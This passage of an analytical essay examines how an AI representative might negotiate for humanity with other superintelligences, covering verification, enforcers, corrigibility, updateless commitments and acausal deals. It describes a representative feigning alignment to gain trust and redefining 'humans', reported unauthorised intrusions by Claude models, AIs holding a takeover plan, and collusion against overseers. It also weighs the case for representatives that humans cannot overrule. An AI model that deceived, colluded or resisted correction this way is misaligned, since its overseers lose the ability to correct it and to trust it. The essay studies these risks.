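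A strong Country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but Country 1 would then know where to attack it and would offer it 0.6, which is what Country 2 expects from war. Country 2 does better to keep the inspectors out, so the two countries fight even though both are able to learn the truth.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making the disclosure conditional. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if Country 1 has made a binding commitment not to exploit the weak point and to offer a strong country, say, 0.7. A strong Country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and Country 1 gets 0.3 from it instead of 0.2. A weak country gets 0.2, as before. The representative could likewise refuse to reveal its mandate until the counterpart had committed to split the difference between the two sides' limits. With limits of 10% and 40%, humans would get 25%.

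DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that commitments of this kind can support any feasible outcome in which each party expects at least as much as it could get if the others were punishing it. They also adapt Oesterheld's simulating programs to parties with secrets, and make sure the programs still stop when there are more than two. But their theorem allows many outcomes, so the parties could still disagree about whether a strong country should get 0.7 or 0.65.

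A bigger limitation is that a party in DiGiovanni and Clifton's model can withhold information but can't disclose anything false. That is reasonable when inspectors are counting tanks, but for a representative's goals, it assumes that somebody has already found a way to tell an AI that has the goals it claims from one that doesn't. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the abilities they study as beyond current systems, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical. Conditional disclosure would make it safer for a representative to present a proof of its goals, but the proof would still have to come from some other method.

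The two sides could also limit what an inspection reveals. They might build a checking program together, let it examine the representative in a sealed facility, and have it report only whether the representative passed. The counterpart would learn nothing about the representative's servers or mandate. Both sides would have to trust the checking program and the facility's seal, and somebody would still need to know how to recognize a faithful representative from its internals.

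### Doing without trust in motives

A counterpart could instead judge a representative by its past conduct. Fearon notes that even announcements that require no sacrifice can be taken seriously if the parties meet often enough, in similar enough circumstances, for a reputation to be worth protecting.

Reputation can work even for a party with poor motives. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) models a seller who deals with buyers repeatedly and is always tempted to cheat them. The buyers don't know how strong the temptation is. However strong it is, a patient seller can earn nearly as much as it would if it could bind itself to its best policy. But some sellers can cheat trusting buyers many times without fully revealing how tempted they are, so a mostly good record is consistent with quite different motives.

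Protecting its reputation gives a representative less reason to be honest when few future dealings remain. Suppose it gains 1 unit from each year in which others trust it, and could gain 20 from a betrayal that ended the trust. If it values later gains as much as earlier ones, it does better to stay honest while more than 20 years of dealings remain and to cheat when fewer do. Dividing the universe may happen only once, and the gain from cheating would be enormous. A patient representative that was only pretending to be aligned would therefore keep many smaller promises so that others would trust it with that division.

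Records of bad behaviour may be more informative. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems or took other unauthorised actions online during security tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and in some cases had internet access only because of a configuration error. Anthropic attributes the incidents to its own security failures and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. It had already described both faults in documents published with earlier models. A counterpart with access to those documents would have had good reason to worry about how a similar AI might pursue a narrow negotiating goal, but couldn't have predicted which promise the AI would break, or when.

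New models also replace old ones quickly, so a representative might have a track record of only a few months. The counterpart could count the records of the representative's predecessors, but only if it knew that the representative had kept their good qualities through retraining.

A jointly built enforcer, such as Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*, relies much less on the past. If the enforcer works and controls enough chips and weapons, an impostor has to keep the agreement like everyone else. The enforcer can also hold successors to the terms. A counterpart that cares only about its own share then has little need to know whether the representative serves humans.

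Humans still need to know whether the representative is aligned, because an enforcer that protects a tenth of the galaxies "for humans" needs a definition of a human, and the representative would probably write it. A faithful representative could allow for copied minds and for people changing their view of who counts, but an impostor could define humans to include its own programs. Another AI that had already secured its own share would have no reason to object, and the enforcer would then defend that definition against the humans who tried to correct it.

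## Human control and binding promises

A counterpart has good reason to want an enforcer that resists correction, because otherwise the humans behind a promise could change their minds after the counterpart has done its part. But people who build a superintelligence want to be able to stop it, because they may discover late that they trained it badly or that it has agreed to something terrible. Their representative can fully bind them only if they cannot overrule it, which would mean it was no longer under their control.

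Suppose a counterpart gains 10 if humans keep a deal and loses 20 if they break it. Let *r* be the chance that humans overrule their representative and break the deal. The deal's expected value to the counterpart is 10(1 − *r*) − 20*r* = 10 − 30*r*, so it should accept only if *r* is below one third. If *r* is 20%, the counterpart accepts, but the deal is worth 4 to it instead of 10, so it will offer humans less in return.

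A small yearly risk of breach adds up over a long treaty. If humans have a 1% chance each year of breaking the treaty, and a breach does the same damage whenever it comes, the total risk of a breach passes one third in the 41st year. A treaty dividing the galaxies would have to last far longer than that.

The counterpart could doubt humans' promise even if it thought they were honest, because a new government might reject its predecessor's treaty, or people might sincerely conclude that their representative was faulty when it signed. Humans could promise to overrule the representative only if it was faulty, but somebody would have to decide what counted as a fault. If humans decided, the counterpart would still have to trust them, and if the counterpart had a say, it could protect a representative that had betrayed the people it represented.

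Humans can avoid part of the conflict by separating control of the representative from control of the treaty. A country can recall its ambassador and still honor the treaty he signed. Similarly, humans could shut down their representative while an enforcer such as Consensus-1 kept enforcing the treaty. But this would give power to an enforcer that humans couldn't correct, and if the treaty itself was a mistake, shutting down the representative would not undo it.

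### Merging with an AI that humans can't correct

Some agreements leave no separate representative to shut down. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, imagines an AI from Earth that wants paperclips meeting an AI from the Andromeda galaxy that wants thumbtacks. Both can work out that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they rewrite themselves as a single AI that pursues a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. This kind of merger, known as a values handshake, has advantages over dividing the universe, because the merged AI can use each resource for whatever it suits best without trading, and it faces outside threats as one party.

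Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AIs' choice between trading and merging with the one companies face. Two companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging removes some of these problems, but the owners then have to keep a larger staff working in their interest. Dai argued that AIs could avoid this last problem because they would only have to check the merged AI once, while building it. He thought this would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI was running, and that any society of AIs might therefore merge into one.

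Such a merger could leave humans without protections they might otherwise share with AIs. Robin Hanson compared living among far more capable robots to retiring abroad. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need a country that respects property. If the robots kept the peace among themselves by law, the same law could protect humans. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai replied that AIs with merged goals would not need law to keep the peace among themselves.

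He also argued that a corrigible AI could seemingly not merge with one that was not corrigible, or was corrigible in a different way. Suppose humanity's representative merges with a paperclip maximizer. If humans can shut down the new AI, the paperclip maximizer has given everything it owns to a machine that others can turn off. If they can't, humans have lost control of everything their representative brought to the merger. Two corrigible AIs would also have difficulty merging if one obeyed the US government and the other obeyed the Chinese government, since the new AI would need a rule for conflicting orders.

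Dai concluded that safety methods meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs. He presented this as a general worry and asked whether others agreed. The worry depends on whether AIs can practically merge, and nobody knows how to extract the goals of two neural networks and average them. A representative that couldn't merge could still trade if an enforcer upheld the agreement, so corrigibility might leave humans with a worse deal without shutting them out completely.

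A merged AI might also neglect human welfare despite giving it substantial weight, which makes the loss of control more serious. A 60–40 weighting of goals doesn't guarantee a 60–40 split of resources. Suppose the merged AI scores each paperclip at 0.6 and each thumbtack at 0.4, and a gram of steel makes either one paperclip or two thumbtacks. A gram then scores 0.6 as a paperclip and 0.8 as thumbtacks, so the AI makes only thumbtacks. Likewise, if human welfare took a lot of resources to produce, the AI might devote none to it. The parties could specify shares of resources instead of weights, but humans could not correct a mistake afterward.

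### Sending an agent that can't give way

Being unable to change your mind can be an advantage in bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) considers a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him when he says $16,000 is his limit. But if he sends an agent whose board has authorised no more than $16,000 and can't meet again for several months, and the seller knows this, the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

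Humans could try to get a better deal by giving their AI representative an instruction that nobody can withdraw. Suppose humans and a counterpart must divide 100 units of a resource, and both get nothing if they disagree. Humans tell their representative to refuse anything less than 60. If the counterpart can see the instruction and knows that it can't be withdrawn, it takes 40 because the alternative is nothing. If it can't see the instruction, it may offer 50, and the representative's refusal leaves both sides with nothing. If it can see the instruction but knows that humans can withdraw it, it can offer 30 and wait, because humans would rather withdraw the instruction and accept 30 than get nothing.

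A corrigible representative is poorly suited to making binding promises, since its principals can always withdraw the instruction to keep them. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the example of chicken, a game in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can commit to not swerving by visibly throwing out the steering wheel. This wouldn't work if the car's owner were in the passenger seat with a spare wheel, and the principals of a corrigible representative are in the same position as that owner.

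An updateless AI, which follows the policy that looked best before it learned certain facts, might keep its word without any outside mechanism. But it would have to keep its word even when its principals told it not to, so it would not be corrigible.

An irrevocable instruction is also dangerous when both sides can use one. If each side has told its agent to refuse less than 60, the two demands add up to 120 and there is no deal. Schelling describes negotiators who bargain by letter and may each sign a final demand before the other's arrives.

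Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that a contract the other side can't see leaves the possible equilibrium outcomes unchanged if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of managing the agent, and if the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expected these conditions usually to fail. When they do, a clause meant only to motivate the agent or share risk with it can also commit the agent to a course of action. Training might similarly make an AI stubborn, even if nobody intended this as a bargaining tactic.

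Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, found that a player can gain by visibly hiring an agent, even if the other player can't see the agent's contract. In their example, one player offers the other either $1 or $5 out of $6 and keeps the rest. If the other refuses, both get nothing. A player acting for himself would accept $1, so the proposer offers him $1. But he could hire an agent who earns a fee only by refusing $1 or accepting $5. If the proposer sees the agent but not the contract, she should offer $5 only if she is at least 80% sure that the agent would refuse $1.

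Koçkesen and Ok argue that a player's opponent should be sure his agent has tough instructions, because nobody would pay for an agent who did what he would have done himself. That inference is weaker for AI, because humans couldn't follow the negotiation without a representative and so would have a reason to send one even if they gave it no tough instructions. The result also requires that the player can't easily renegotiate the agent's contract after the game begins, but a corrigible AI's principals can.

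Delegation can also help both sides. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) studied games in which each player sends an agent and everyone knows the agents' contracts. It showed that any outcome that can't be improved for one player without hurting another can become the game's only equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one such outcome. As with program equilibrium, the players would still have to choose among many such outcomes.

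### Approval by the principals

Humans could keep a veto until the representative signs, then give it up. The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) describes international negotiations as a two-level game. Negotiators reach a tentative agreement, and then each side's constituents decide whether to ratify it. He calls the agreements a side would ratify its win-set, and a deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap. Before the Falklands War, Britain or Argentina rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons. Putnam thinks war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that the win-sets didn't overlap.

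Ratification helps a counterpart by revealing a refusal before the counterpart has handed anything over. The earlier deal was worth −2 when humans had a 40% chance of breaking it. If that 40% is entirely the chance that humans will dislike the terms as soon as they see them, an early vote leaves the counterpart with a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of wasting some time, so the deal is worth almost 6. But the vote doesn't reduce the risk that humans will change their minds years later.

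Putnam's idea of ratification includes more than formal votes. If a government agrees to an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the unions refuse to cooperate, he counts that as failed ratification. He calls this involuntary defection, because the negotiator wanted to keep the promise but couldn't. Workers at power stations and chip factories could defeat a treaty with an AI in the same way.

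The veto is a blunt form of control, because the principals can only accept or reject the whole agreement, and any amendment reopens the negotiation. Putnam quotes Lynn Martin, a member of Congress who supported the 1986 tax reform bill despite her worries about it, because the alternative was no reform. A veto protects humans only from deals that are worse than no deal. This may be a low standard, since humans who expected a war if they refused would ratify some very bad treaties.

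In both published scenarios, the AIs bargain first and humans approve afterwards. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders approve only the decoy, so they never ratify the real agreement. Officials don't send the AIs back for better terms in either story.

In the later scenario, humans keep some power to withdraw from the treaty while factories are still making the new chips. But withdrawing is dangerous, because in the AI Futures Project's account, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are ready to return to their takeover plan if the treaty collapses. Meanwhile, the shutdown of most AI computing badly damages the economy, and the AIs all advise every country to keep to the agreement. Once Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, humans, including those born later who never had a vote, largely lose the power to withdraw.

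### Limits on what the representative may sign

Principals could instead let their representative make binding promises within a limited mandate. The counterpart would not have to wait for humans to approve each clause, and humans would know the worst agreement the representative could legitimately sign.

*Bilateral Commitment* analyses a similar arrangement, in which two players who can't sign binding agreements can each commit to a set of actions instead of a single one. This lets them reach a wide range of outcomes, but in almost every game these are inefficient, meaning another outcome would be better for both players.

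A narrow mandate can also protect humans from extortion. Schelling gives the example of two countries negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars. One might threaten to raise an unrelated tariff unless it gets its way. If the other country's delegates have no authority even to consider other goods, the first country has to save its threat for later. A representative with authority over space but not over Earth would have a similar defence against a demand for the Pacific Ocean. The counterpart could still threaten the representative's principals directly, so this works best if they are hard to reach or have bound themselves not to widen the mandate.

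But the same limits can prevent useful bargains. Schelling imagines two projects, each of which costs 3 and must be carried out by one party alone. Suppose each is worth 4 to humans and 2 to their counterpart. The counterpart would never pay 3 for a project worth 2 to it, so if the representative has to negotiate the projects separately, humans pay for both and gain 2. If the representative can link them, it can credibly threaten to abandon both unless the counterpart carries out one. The counterpart then pays 3 for two projects together worth 4 to it, and humans gain 5.

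Human control and binding promises still conflict within the mandate. If humans can withdraw the mandate during the talks, promises made under it are uncertain, and if they can't, they must accept whatever the representative chooses from the permitted set. They could make the mandate irrevocable for a fixed period, like the instructions from Schelling's board, but a superintelligence could commit them to a lot in a month.

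### Exchange in stages and a price for leaving

If the parties can divide a deal into small steps, neither has to risk much at once. Suppose they split the earlier deal, with gains of 10 and losses of 20, into ten equal stages. In each stage, the counterpart gains 1 if humans perform and loses 2 if they don't. If the 40% chance that humans will break the deal at some point is spread evenly, the chance of a breach in each stage is about 5%. The counterpart stops at the first breach and keeps what it has already gained, so the whole exchange is worth about 6.8 to it on average, instead of −2.

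In a staged agreement, humans keep the right to stop after any stage, but they can't recover what they have already handed over. Staging also makes the agreement slower to carry out, and the counterpart can stop too. Some agreements can't be divided into stages. Two AIs can replace their chips a few at a time, as they do in *AI 2027*, but it is hard to see how a representative could complete a tenth of a merger and then wait for the results before continuing.

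Another compromise is to let humans withdraw from an agreement for a price. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes contracts for automated negotiators that set such a price. Because circumstances may change after signing, these contracts can make deals possible that neither side would accept if it had to commit fully.

In the running example, suppose humans must pay the counterpart 10 if they break the deal. The counterpart then loses 10 from a breach instead of 20, so it can accept any risk of breach below one half. If the payment is 20, it loses nothing and can accept any risk short of certainty. But humans have to make the payment binding, perhaps by placing the property beforehand with an enforcer they can't overrule. They could then still change their minds about the treaty, but they couldn't withhold the payment. For a treaty that divided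 the galaxies, a sufficient payment might be most of what humans own.

### Humans binding themselves

People already make promises that later governments keep, often without an enforcement mechanism. Putnam's main example is the 1978 Bonn summit agreement. Germany and Japan irreversibly carried out their parts more than six months before the American president acted on his promise to decontrol oil prices, and nearly two years before that decision took effect. The agreement did not divide the commitments into stages to protect them, so the president could have taken the benefits and broken his promise. But hardly anyone in his administration treated the pledge as irrelevant, because breaking it would have done serious political and diplomatic damage.

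That is encouraging evidence about humans, but the governments at Bonn expected to keep dealing with one another, whereas superintelligences might divide the universe only once.

Public opinion can also bind a government to a promise. Schelling describes union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks to show management that they would lose their positions if they settled for less. This works only if the commitment is public. In both scenarios the division of space is secret, so voters can't punish a president for breaking it, and the AIs have to rely almost entirely on Consensus-1.

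Laws could make a treaty harder to leave. Suppose humans can withdraw only if five countries all agree, and each has a 40% chance of ever wanting to. If the countries decide independently, the chance that all five will want to leave is about 1%, and the deal's value to the counterpart rises from −2 to 9.7. If a single scare would change all their minds at once, the chance stays at 40% and the counterpart gains no protection.

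The same rule would be a dangerous way to control the representative. If each of the five countries had an 80% chance of recognising that the representative was faulty, and they judged independently, all five would agree to shut it down only about 33% of the time. Humans would do better to let any one country suspend the representative, but require all five to agree before leaving a treaty it had already signed. They could then stop a faulty representative from signing anything more, but they would probably have to keep the promises it had already made.

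## Promises a representative might make that its principals would reject

An AI can want exactly what humans want and still disagree with them about which promises to make. The disagreement is sharpest over commitments that looked good before certain facts became known but look bad afterwards.

### A coin that has already landed

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A perfectly honest being that can predict your choices has tossed a fair coin. It tells you the coin landed tails and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would pay on tails. Nothing else depends on what you do, and you will never meet the being again.

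Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying loses you $100. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned how the coin fell. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, you should refuse under both causal decision theory, which counts only what your choice can cause, and evidential decision theory, which treats your choice as evidence about the world.

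A symmetrical version makes paying look more sensible. The being asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who would pay either way always end up with $9,900, and people who would never pay end up with nothing.

A representative could face a choice like the one about the $100, but with its principals' resources. Suppose humanity's representative and a paperclip maximizer each conclude, before either knows which will be stronger, that the stronger should give the weaker a tenth of the galaxies. Humans with no galaxies would gain far more from a tenth than humans with all of them would lose by giving up a tenth, so the policy looks good in advance. If the representative then turns out to be stronger and hands over a tenth, its principals see those galaxies turned into paperclips and get nothing in return.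 But if they were likely to overrule the transfer, the paperclip maximizer could have predicted that, and it would have had no reason to help them if they had been weaker.

### Why principals might refuse to pay

The principals may reason about decisions differently from their representative. Even if they accept causal decision theory, they would not object to every promise to pay a being that predicts the representative's behaviour. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) points out that causal decision theory itself advises an agent to stop using it for future dilemmas, while still using it for those already under way. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) reaches a similar result for agents that can rewrite themselves, which should adopt a policy that takes account only of what the rewriting can still affect. Causal theorists who appointed a representative in January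 would therefore want it to pay a being that made its prediction in February, but not one that made it the previous December.

The disagreement might instead be about probabilities. One commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second being, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. If *p* is the chance of meeting the second being instead of the first, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000*p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. A representative that puts *p* at 10% and principals who put it at 50% will disagree about whether to pay, even if they all favour updateless reasoning. New evidence may not settle the disagreement, because an updateless agent acts on its prior beliefs, and they disagree about what those should have been.

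Principals could also accept both the reasoning and the odds but object that nobody asked them. Another commenter described a lottery with 100 tickets at $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. The sellers reach your house with two tickets left, one of them the winner. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Some readers thought you would owe him the money, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others said you would really be paying to keep a friend or to encourage him to do the same again. One reader doubted that Bob's story matched Nesov's, because Bob might have given you the prize even if you were someone who wouldn't repay him.

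An AI that acts for all of humanity is in Bob's position, except that many of its principals can't spare the $100. It could address this objection by asking them beforehand which kinds of bet they would accept, and up to what size. The size matters a lot. Commenters on Nesov's post replaced the $100 with fifteen murders, and then with the destruction of the visible universe. One replied that anyone who seems to face such a choice has more likely gone insane. If a representative concluded that it should sacrifice a city because of how a coin might have landed, it would probably have made a mistake in its reasoning, and a fixed limit would protect its principals even if it never noticed the mistake.

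### Whose decision theory to use

It may be hard for an aligned AI to use its principals' own decision theory, because most people don't have one and philosophers disagree about which is right. Even a single principal with a settled theory may give unclear guidance, because a causal decision theorist would decide one way in person but tell a delegate to decide another way in future.

The AI could instead adopt its principals' values and choose the methods itself, much as Pitkin's Jones sends someone better with figures to the financial conference. But people can check arithmetic, whereas they can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to pay the $100. In the world where the coin landed tails, those who refuse are $100 richer. Greater intelligence might not settle the disagreement either. Agents that start with causal decision theory and rewrite themselves still treat predictions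 made before the rewrite as beyond their influence, so they end up making different decisions from agents that started with another theory.

An AI's decision theory might also be an accident of its training. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an experiment in which Kimi K2.6, a Chinese language model, played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator −1. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and scored each answer by its average result against the other 15. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, each cooperator scores −0.07 and each defector 1.07. Training reinforced the answers that beat the group average, so it favoured defection, even though each answer would have scored 1 if all 16 had cooperated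 and 0 if all had defected.

The training also changed Kimi's answers outside the games. Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory when the researchers asked it directly. On a set of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 of its answers moved from the evidential to the causal side, and only two moved the other way. The researchers designed the training to produce this effect with few resources and don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory, a close relative of the updateless view, 100 times out of 100. People who appointed one of those models might therefore get a representative that favoured paying the $100, whatever their own view.

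What principals would accept on reflection is probably the best standard of the three, because it lets them learn from the AI without letting it decide the question. But if the representative guides their reflection, it may lead them to the answer it already prefers, and people who start from different views may never agree. In the meantime, the representative could keep to commitments that both sides of the dispute would endorse, such as those it makes before anyone has predicted its behaviour, and keep any other commitments small, though this requires time and it might not have much.

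### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that AIs that care only about consequences will want to make commitments as early as possible. Such an AI threatens others whenever it expects them to give in, and it gives in to credible threats itself, however unfair their origin, so whoever commits first can dictate terms to everyone else. Regardless of clock time, an AI is late if it learns of a rival's commitment before making its own, so it can lose the race by thinking too carefully about the rival. Kokotajlo regards becoming updateless as a particularly drastic move because it amounts to making a great many commitments at once.

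Early commitments can be disastrous when they are incompatible. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies, but use different rules for what counts as bullying. Suppose they must divide 100 galaxies, and the first AI can use all 100 while the second can use only 50. Under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, each gets 50. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each gets the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for, which gives about 67 to the first AI and 33 to the second. If each AI has bound itself to the rule that favours it, their claims add up to about 117 galaxies, so each sees the other as a bully and they go to war.

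A race of this kind is especially bad for a representative's principals. Consulting them takes time, so pressure to commit early discourages the representative from consulting them. Anyone who wants to threaten an aligned AI also has to threaten something humans value. Kokotajlo says that if such an AI fought with many other value systems, we would wish we had built a paperclip maximizer instead.

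One objection is that an AI clever enough to matter would foresee the danger. Kokotajlo replies that AIs have an incentive to commit before thinking, so an AI may be less wise when it commits than we are now. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among humans. He answers that an AI can bind itself by altering its own code, which humans can't do, and that some AIs may have little reason to fear retaliation. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to that resolution. But he is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

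*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed that an AI could resist the pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and then claimed only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from growing into a disaster.

A representative could also try to deter greedy demands by sometimes rejecting them. Suppose that 50–50 is a fair split of 100 units and a counterpart has committed itself to taking 60. If the representative accepts only 80% of the time, the counterpart gets 48 on average, less than the 50 it would get from a fair split. But this deters only a counterpart that expects it. If the counterpart committed itself earlier, after guessing wrongly how the representative would respond, humans get 32 on average and both sides get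 nothing a fifth of the time.

### Changing a commitment after learning more

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose that an agent should keep its commitments but revise them when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered. Their example is a game of chicken in which Alice faces a driver who can predict her. Alice gets 0 if she drives on and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor drives on, and −10 if they crash. A policy of never swerving seems ideal, because the predictor will foresee it and give way. Then Alice sees the other car keep coming, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers never swerve, whatever they predict.

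A closed-minded updateless agent would stick to its policy and crash. An open-minded one asks what probability *c* it should have assigned to such drivers at the start, had it known they were possible. Never swerving is worth −10*c* on average, while swerving whenever the other car keeps coming is worth −1, so Alice should swerve if *c* is above one tenth.

But an ordinary predictor can exploit this by driving straight at Alice to give her the idea. She then swerves and gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't in general both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy its revised beliefs favour, and they would accept the exploitation.

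If an updateless representative were open-minded, its principals would have some influence over it, because their objections might raise considerations it had missed. A counterpart could exploit this by suggesting objections to the principals that served the counterpart's interests.

Strict updatelessness can also become very expensive. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024), the being from Nesov's story keeps coming back with new requests based on a single coin toss. If the being would have paid another $10,000 on heads for each request, each payment looks as good from before the toss as the first one did, so a strictly updateless agent would never stop paying. After a thousand visits, the agent would have paid $100,000 for the sake of a world that it knows didn't happen, and most principals would surely have wanted it to stop long before. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't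 solve most problems*, thinks it unlikely that a fully satisfactory version of updatelessness exists, that superintelligences would adopt it automatically, or that it would make bargaining among them much better. If Soto is right, a representative can't rely on its counterparts having solved these problems.

### Changes that leave no principal worse off

Some commitments should be much easier for principals to accept. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied *safe* Pareto improvements, which change delegates' instructions so that no principal does worse than under the original instructions, no matter how the delegates would have played. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the idea grew out of surrogate goals, which Oesterheld proposed in 2016.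 An AI with a surrogate goal might care about a worthless object as well as about humans, in the hope that anyone who wants to threaten it will threaten the object rather than the humans.

Suppose a representative and a counterpart's delegate can each either demand most of a resource or yield. The first number in each cell is what humans get.

| What the delegates do | Original instructions | New instructions |
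| --- | --- | --- |
| Both demand | −10, −10 | 2, 2 |
| Only the representative demands | 6, 2 | 6, 2 |
| Only the counterpart's delegate demands | 2, 6 | 2, 6 |
| Both yield | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

Under the original instructions, two demands lead to war. Under the new ones, they lead to a stalemate in which each side takes 2 and the rest goes unused, but the delegates must bargain as if the stalemate were worth −10. The delegates then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands, and every result is at least as good for both sides as the one it replaces.

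The new instructions help only if the delegates act as though a stalemate were still worth −10, when it is really worth 2. Suppose that each delegate originally demands with a probability of one in seven, which is an equilibrium of this game. Each side then gets about 3.71 on average under the original instructions and 3.96 under the new ones. If the delegates instead valued the stalemate at 2, demanding would never be worse than yielding and would sometimes be better. Both would demand, and each side would get only 2, which is less than under the original instructions, even though the stalemate itself would be less harmful.

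Comparing two games usually requires a guess about how people will play them. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether Alice and Bob should play chicken or receive $5 each, where the better choice depends on how they would play chicken. A safe Pareto improvement avoids the guess, but only under certain assumptions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) formally states the main one, which is that delegates will play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and neither contains a move that is always worse than another. A superintelligence might play them differently if it knew that a stalemate in one of them was harmless.

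The two sides also need good evidence that both delegates have given up war, since a delegate that secretly kept the option could threaten one that had lost it. The original instructions must also be the ones the principals would have given if war were still possible. If principals know that the worst result is now a stalemate, they may tell their delegates to demand more from the start, and each side again ends up with 2.

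*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to programs that read each other's code. Each program first works out what the original programs would have done. If the result is wasteful and both programs are willing to renegotiate, they switch to an outcome better for both. Under certain conditions on the players' beliefs, this guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, which is 2 in the table. That minimum could be much lower for humans dividing a fixed stock of galaxies, because an outcome in which the other side takes everything is also efficient.

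Principals have little reason to reject a change that can't hurt them, but they might rule it out without meaning to. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AIs or the humans overseeing them could first make commitments incompatible with such a change. For example, a strict rule against changing goals without permission would stop a representative from adopting a surrogate goal when it couldn't reach anyone to ask.

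### Agreements that principals cannot observe

An acausal agreement is harder for principals to check than a treaty, because the parties never communicate and there is no text to read. Suppose a representative spends 2% of its principals' resources making something that a distant civilisation values, reasoning that the civilisation has predicted this and is doing something equally useful for humans. The civilisation may be so far away that no signal from it will ever reach Earth. The principals see only that the resources are gone, and a misaligned AI that liked making such things could give them the same explanation.

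Even an honest representative could badly misjudge whether a distant partner will reciprocate. If each unit it gives up gets humans the equivalent of three when the partner reciprocates, the agreement is worthwhile only if the chance of reciprocation is above one third. The representative might estimate that chance at 50% when it should have said 5%, and nothing would ever correct the error, whereas a bad treaty with a neighbour eventually fails visibly.

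Since people can't inspect the agreement, they would have to oversee the reasoning behind it. They could require the representative to record, before it acts, who it thinks the partner is, why it expects the partner to reciprocate, and how much it intends to give. They could also test it on cases like Nesov's with different sums at stake, and repeat the tests after every round of training, since the Kimi experiment suggests training can shift the answers. A second AI could review the records, but *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) warns that some decision theories could help powerful agents collude against their overseers, even when the agents are meant to check each other. So the representative best suited to acausal agreements could be the hardest to check with another AI.

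A stricter rule would forbid the representative from thinking about distant superintelligences until humans understood the subject better. Humans would give up whatever they might gain from such agreements, but the rule could also protect them. In acausal bargaining, as Kokotajlo describes it, others make decisions by predicting your thoughts, so they have little reason to threaten an AI that will never consider the threat. The rule would be hard to enforce, though, because AIs increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning.

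A budget would be easier for people to enforce. They could vote in advance to let the representative spend, say, a thousandth of its resources on partners it can't contact. They would be consenting to the policy before anyone knew whether it would help them, which at least answers the complaint that nobody asked them. Someone other than the representative would still need to track the spending.

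## How a representative can fail the people it speaks for

A representative could stay within every limit on its spending and promises and still bargain badly for humans. Economists study this problem in agency theory, where a principal relies on an agent who has different interests or better information. The agent may do things the principal can't see, such as dropping a demand to finish early. It may also know things the principal doesn't, such as how much the other side would have conceded. If an AI comes back from a negotiation with 20% of the reachable galaxies, its principals can't tell whether that was the most anyone could have won or 40% was available.

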